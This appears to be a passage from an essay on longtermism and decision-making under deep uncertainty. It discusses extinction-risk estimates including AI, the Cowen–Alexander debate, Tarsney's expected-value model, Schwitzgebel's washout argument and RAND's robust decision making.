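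But many warnings of catastrophe involve ordinary probabilities over decades. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 implies about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, without counting anyone not yet born. People routinely act on much smaller risks. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet when cycling 35 miles, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. A skeptic who thinks 0.38% is far too high is disagreeing about the evidence, and the objection to tiny probabilities doesn't help settle that disagreement.

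A donor also has to ask how much her money would reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending would save 80,000 people alive today in expectation, at $12,500 each. The best public health programs save a life for about $3,000. At this lower bound, the case for spending on AI does depend on future generations, but it wouldn't if the chance were ten times as high, because saving a life would then cost $1,250.

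Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to a shortcut that longtermists use. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell was defending the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. He argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad replies that people can invent endless high-stakes hypotheses. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would readily give this hypothesis a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

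Thorstad doesn't think the time of perils is as silly as that, but he points out that it supports the largest estimates only if the risk is something like 10–20% this century, falls within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stays down for a million years or longer without exception. He sees no reason to start by giving all of that together a 1% probability. He adds that each appeal to a small chance lowers a project's expected value, so someone who relies on four separate 1% chances has divided it by 100 million.

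Chappell answered in the comments that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He said that Thorstad's earlier paper had treated an "inconclusive" case for the hypothesis as a refutation, and that the carols were far less credible than the hypothesis. Chappell is right that an unproven hypothesis can still matter a great deal, but somebody does have to argue for the 1%, as Thorstad says. Multiplying the parts needs the same care as it did with Trump's nomination, because a civilization able to cut its risk 10,000-fold might well be able to keep it low.

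### Cowen, Alexander and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Uncertainty can also be used to argue for going ahead with something dangerous. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone redoing history would gladly accept the press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also warned that people who keep arguing about such futures talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a world whose many parts work together.

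Cowen argued for going ahead with AI without claiming that it was safe. He supported research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it. His main argument was a comparison between going ahead and holding back. He imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody could stay on the ground, because the long period without radical technological change was ending anyway. If Americans held back, he argued, they would face the upheaval without the benefits, and China might take the lead.

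Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain, and "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander couldn't tell which argument Cowen had in mind, so he considered several, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Cowen might have meant that the base rate of human extinction is very low. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and for AI one can choose the base rate to suit the conclusion. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species descended from an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100%.

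Or Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one possibility among many, which mistakenly treats the possibilities as equally likely. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit. Finally, he might have meant that we should ignore a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the pandemic that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, and then opposed precautions.

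Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make extinction improbable, and Cowen suggests that it does by repeating the phrase "distant possibility." Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and asked for Cowen's number. But he hardly addressed Cowen's comparison between going ahead and holding back, and that comparison doesn't depend on AI being safe.

The comparison itself rests on forecasts. Cowen expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, thought an American lead would be valuable, and ruled out international cooperation. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI even in the medium term, it is hard to see how he could know that the good will outweigh the bad. Radical agnosticism supports going ahead no more than it supports stopping.

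Uncertainty about AI doesn't support a high estimate of the danger either. Alexander says that someone with no information at all about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance. A forecaster has to know something about AI to get any number, high or low.

### How long an effect lasts

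A longtermist needs both a risk worth reducing and a benefit that lasts. A country's ban on a poison, for example, stops making a difference if a later parliament repeals it, or once a later parliament would have passed the same ban anyway.

If there is a constant 0.1% chance each year that something cancels the effect, its half-life is about 690 years, and its expected duration is 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years. The expected duration is longer than the half-life because a few effects last several thousand years and raise the average. After 10,000 years, the chance that the effect still matters is about 0.005%.

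A ban that saves ten lives a year would therefore save about 10,000 lives in expectation. Using this figure instead of multiplying ten lives by a billion years is the kind of adjustment for ignorance that Pinker asks for. Even after the adjustment, most of the 10,000 lives would be saved after the first century.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance that an effect ends makes its expected duration longer. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The effect would last 100 years on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected duration is 5,050 years. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 200 years.

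### Tarsney's model

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses this kind of calculation to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he estimates would add 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of human extinction, for example by studying dangerous pathogens. He asks whether the second is worth more if one counts only its effects more than 1,000 years from now.

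He calls the events that cancel an effect "exogenous nullifying events". If the money helps humanity survive, a later catastrophe could still wipe humanity out. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether the donor's money worked. In simplified form, the expected value of the spending is

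$$p \int_0^{T} V(t)\, e^{-rt}\, dt$$

Here *p* is the increase in the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years, *V*(*t*) is the value of civilization *t* years after that, *r* is the yearly rate of events that would cancel the effect, and *T* is the time when life becomes impossible. The factor e⁻ʳᵗ is the chance that no such event has happened by time *t*.

Tarsney deliberately chose figures unfavorable to longtermism. He assumed that if everyone alive worked only on humanity's survival for 1,000 years, they would raise the chance of survival by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the roughly 10¹⁶ hours humanity would work in that time. That makes *p*, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

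He then considered two futures. In one, people stay on Earth and civilization produces six billion years of healthy life annually, roughly as it does now. If *r* is 0.1%, the donation is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion × 1,000, or about 0.12 years of healthy life, far less than 10,000. In the other, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time because it depends on the volume of a sphere.

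The table gives the value of spending on survival as a multiple of the value of spending on public health:

| Rate of cancelling events | People stay on Earth | People settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

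If people settle space, donating to survival is the better choice as long as cancelling events come less often than about once in 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, the threshold is about once in 80 million years. The rate matters far more if people settle space. Making cancelling events ten times rarer can then make the donation 10,000 times as valuable, because its effect lasts for more years and the later years contain many more people.

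The results on Earth depend heavily on *p*, the reduction in risk that $1 million buys. A 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd, which Tarsney cites, puts this at one in ten million, five million times Tarsney's own figure. With Todd's estimate, spending on survival would be the better choice on Earth alone, even if cancelling events came every 17 years. So a donor's choice may depend less on the distant future than on what her money can achieve this century.

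Tarsney thinks settling on any single row would be overconfident. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is at most one cancelling event per million years. Those two guesses are enough to make spending on survival about 47 times as valuable as spending on public health. But nearly all of that value comes from a future with a one-in-a-million chance of happening, in which the donation still has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference.

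Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if people are willing to maximize expected value whatever the odds, but that it may otherwise depend on debatable views about the future. This partly vindicates Pinker. An anonymous reviewer of the paper thought the chance of some of its more extravagant futures might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls that overconfident but admits that such judgments are partly subjective. For a donor who shares Todd's view of what money can achieve, the case relies less on extravagant futures.

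Even if the case for longtermism holds, the model doesn't support equal concern for every future age. If one cancelling event is expected every 100,000 years, 99% of the donation's value comes within about a million years. Tarsney suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. He also expects reforms of institutions or values to be easier to undo than extinction, which would put them nearer the top of the table.

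### Effects that wash out

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that people should ignore the effects of their actions a billion years from now. One of his arguments is about how probabilities compound. In a shorter version for *The Latecomer*, he supposes that an action's good effects have a 10% chance of continuing through each million years. The chance that they last a billion years is then 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so even a trillion happy lives at the end would add nothing worth considering.

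The calculation is right, but it weakens only arguments that rely on extremely distant benefits. A 10% chance of lasting a million years is equivalent to about a 0.00023% chance of cancellation each year, or an expected duration of more than 400,000 years. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, that rate falls between those at which a longtermist intervention is worth 33,000 and 47 million times as much as public health. Schwitzgebel's figures are therefore compatible with a great deal of longtermism. He accepts that people should worry about extinction, but wants them to base that worry on modest guesses about the next few hundred years.

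Schwitzgebel's other arguments are about whether anyone can tell good effects from bad. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it. Schwitzgebel uses the example to show how easily someone can recommend a nuclear war with longtermist arithmetic. The war raises the odds of survival because the invented 0.1-point improvement lasts for a hundred centuries, but nobody has evidence that fear would last that long.

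Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can foresee only a tiny part of the effects of their actions, since even small acts can change who is born in later generations. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation, and someone deciding whether to help a stranger across the road can ignore them. She found other cases harder. Saving children from malaria, for example, may change the size of the population, and there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad results, with no obvious way to weigh them. Tarsney thinks the good and bad effects of human survival are unlikely to balance almost exactly. But his model requires a precise probability for each outcome, so it can't give an answer to a donor who can only say that the total might be very good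 or very bad.

### Plans that do not need a confident forecast

Planners can sometimes avoid the problem by looking for a policy that does tolerably well in many different futures. Imagine a seaside town that doesn't know how far the sea will rise. It can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall on foundations wide enough to let it add height later. The table gives the total cost of construction and flooding, in millions of euros:

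| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest excess over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Extendable wall | 15 | 45 | 60 | 10 |

The extendable wall costs more than the cheapest option in all three futures, but never by more than €10 million. The town can choose it without deciding which future is most likely.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) develops this idea into a method called robust decision making, created at RAND. The method is designed for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or which outcomes are desirable. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, and planners search them for cases in which a proposed policy does badly. They then revise the policy and test it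 again. The resulting policies tend to be adaptive, meaning they change as new information arrives.

The researchers applied the method to economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy they considered did badly in some plausible futures. The best-performing policy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted the measures each year, but relaxed the effort if it became too expensive. It performed well under four ways of ranking outcomes. In *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), the same researchers recommend a similar "safety valve" for climate policy, to cut emissions without excessive cost.

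The method's main weakness is that it can test a policy only against the futures somebody has put into the computer. Planners in 1937 could have run a million scenarios with different rates of growth and invention without including nuclear fission. Lempert's team tried to reduce this danger by asking colleagues to imagine surprises and adding those to the model. The team's best policy still did badly in a few futures, and they worked out what a government would be betting on if it ignored those futures.

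Planners still need probabilities to decide whether to make that bet and which futures are plausible enough to include. The method also works best when people can learn from their mistakes. The town can raise its wall after a bad flood, but nobody can revise a policy after human extinction, so planners would have to decide beforehand how much to spend on preventing it.
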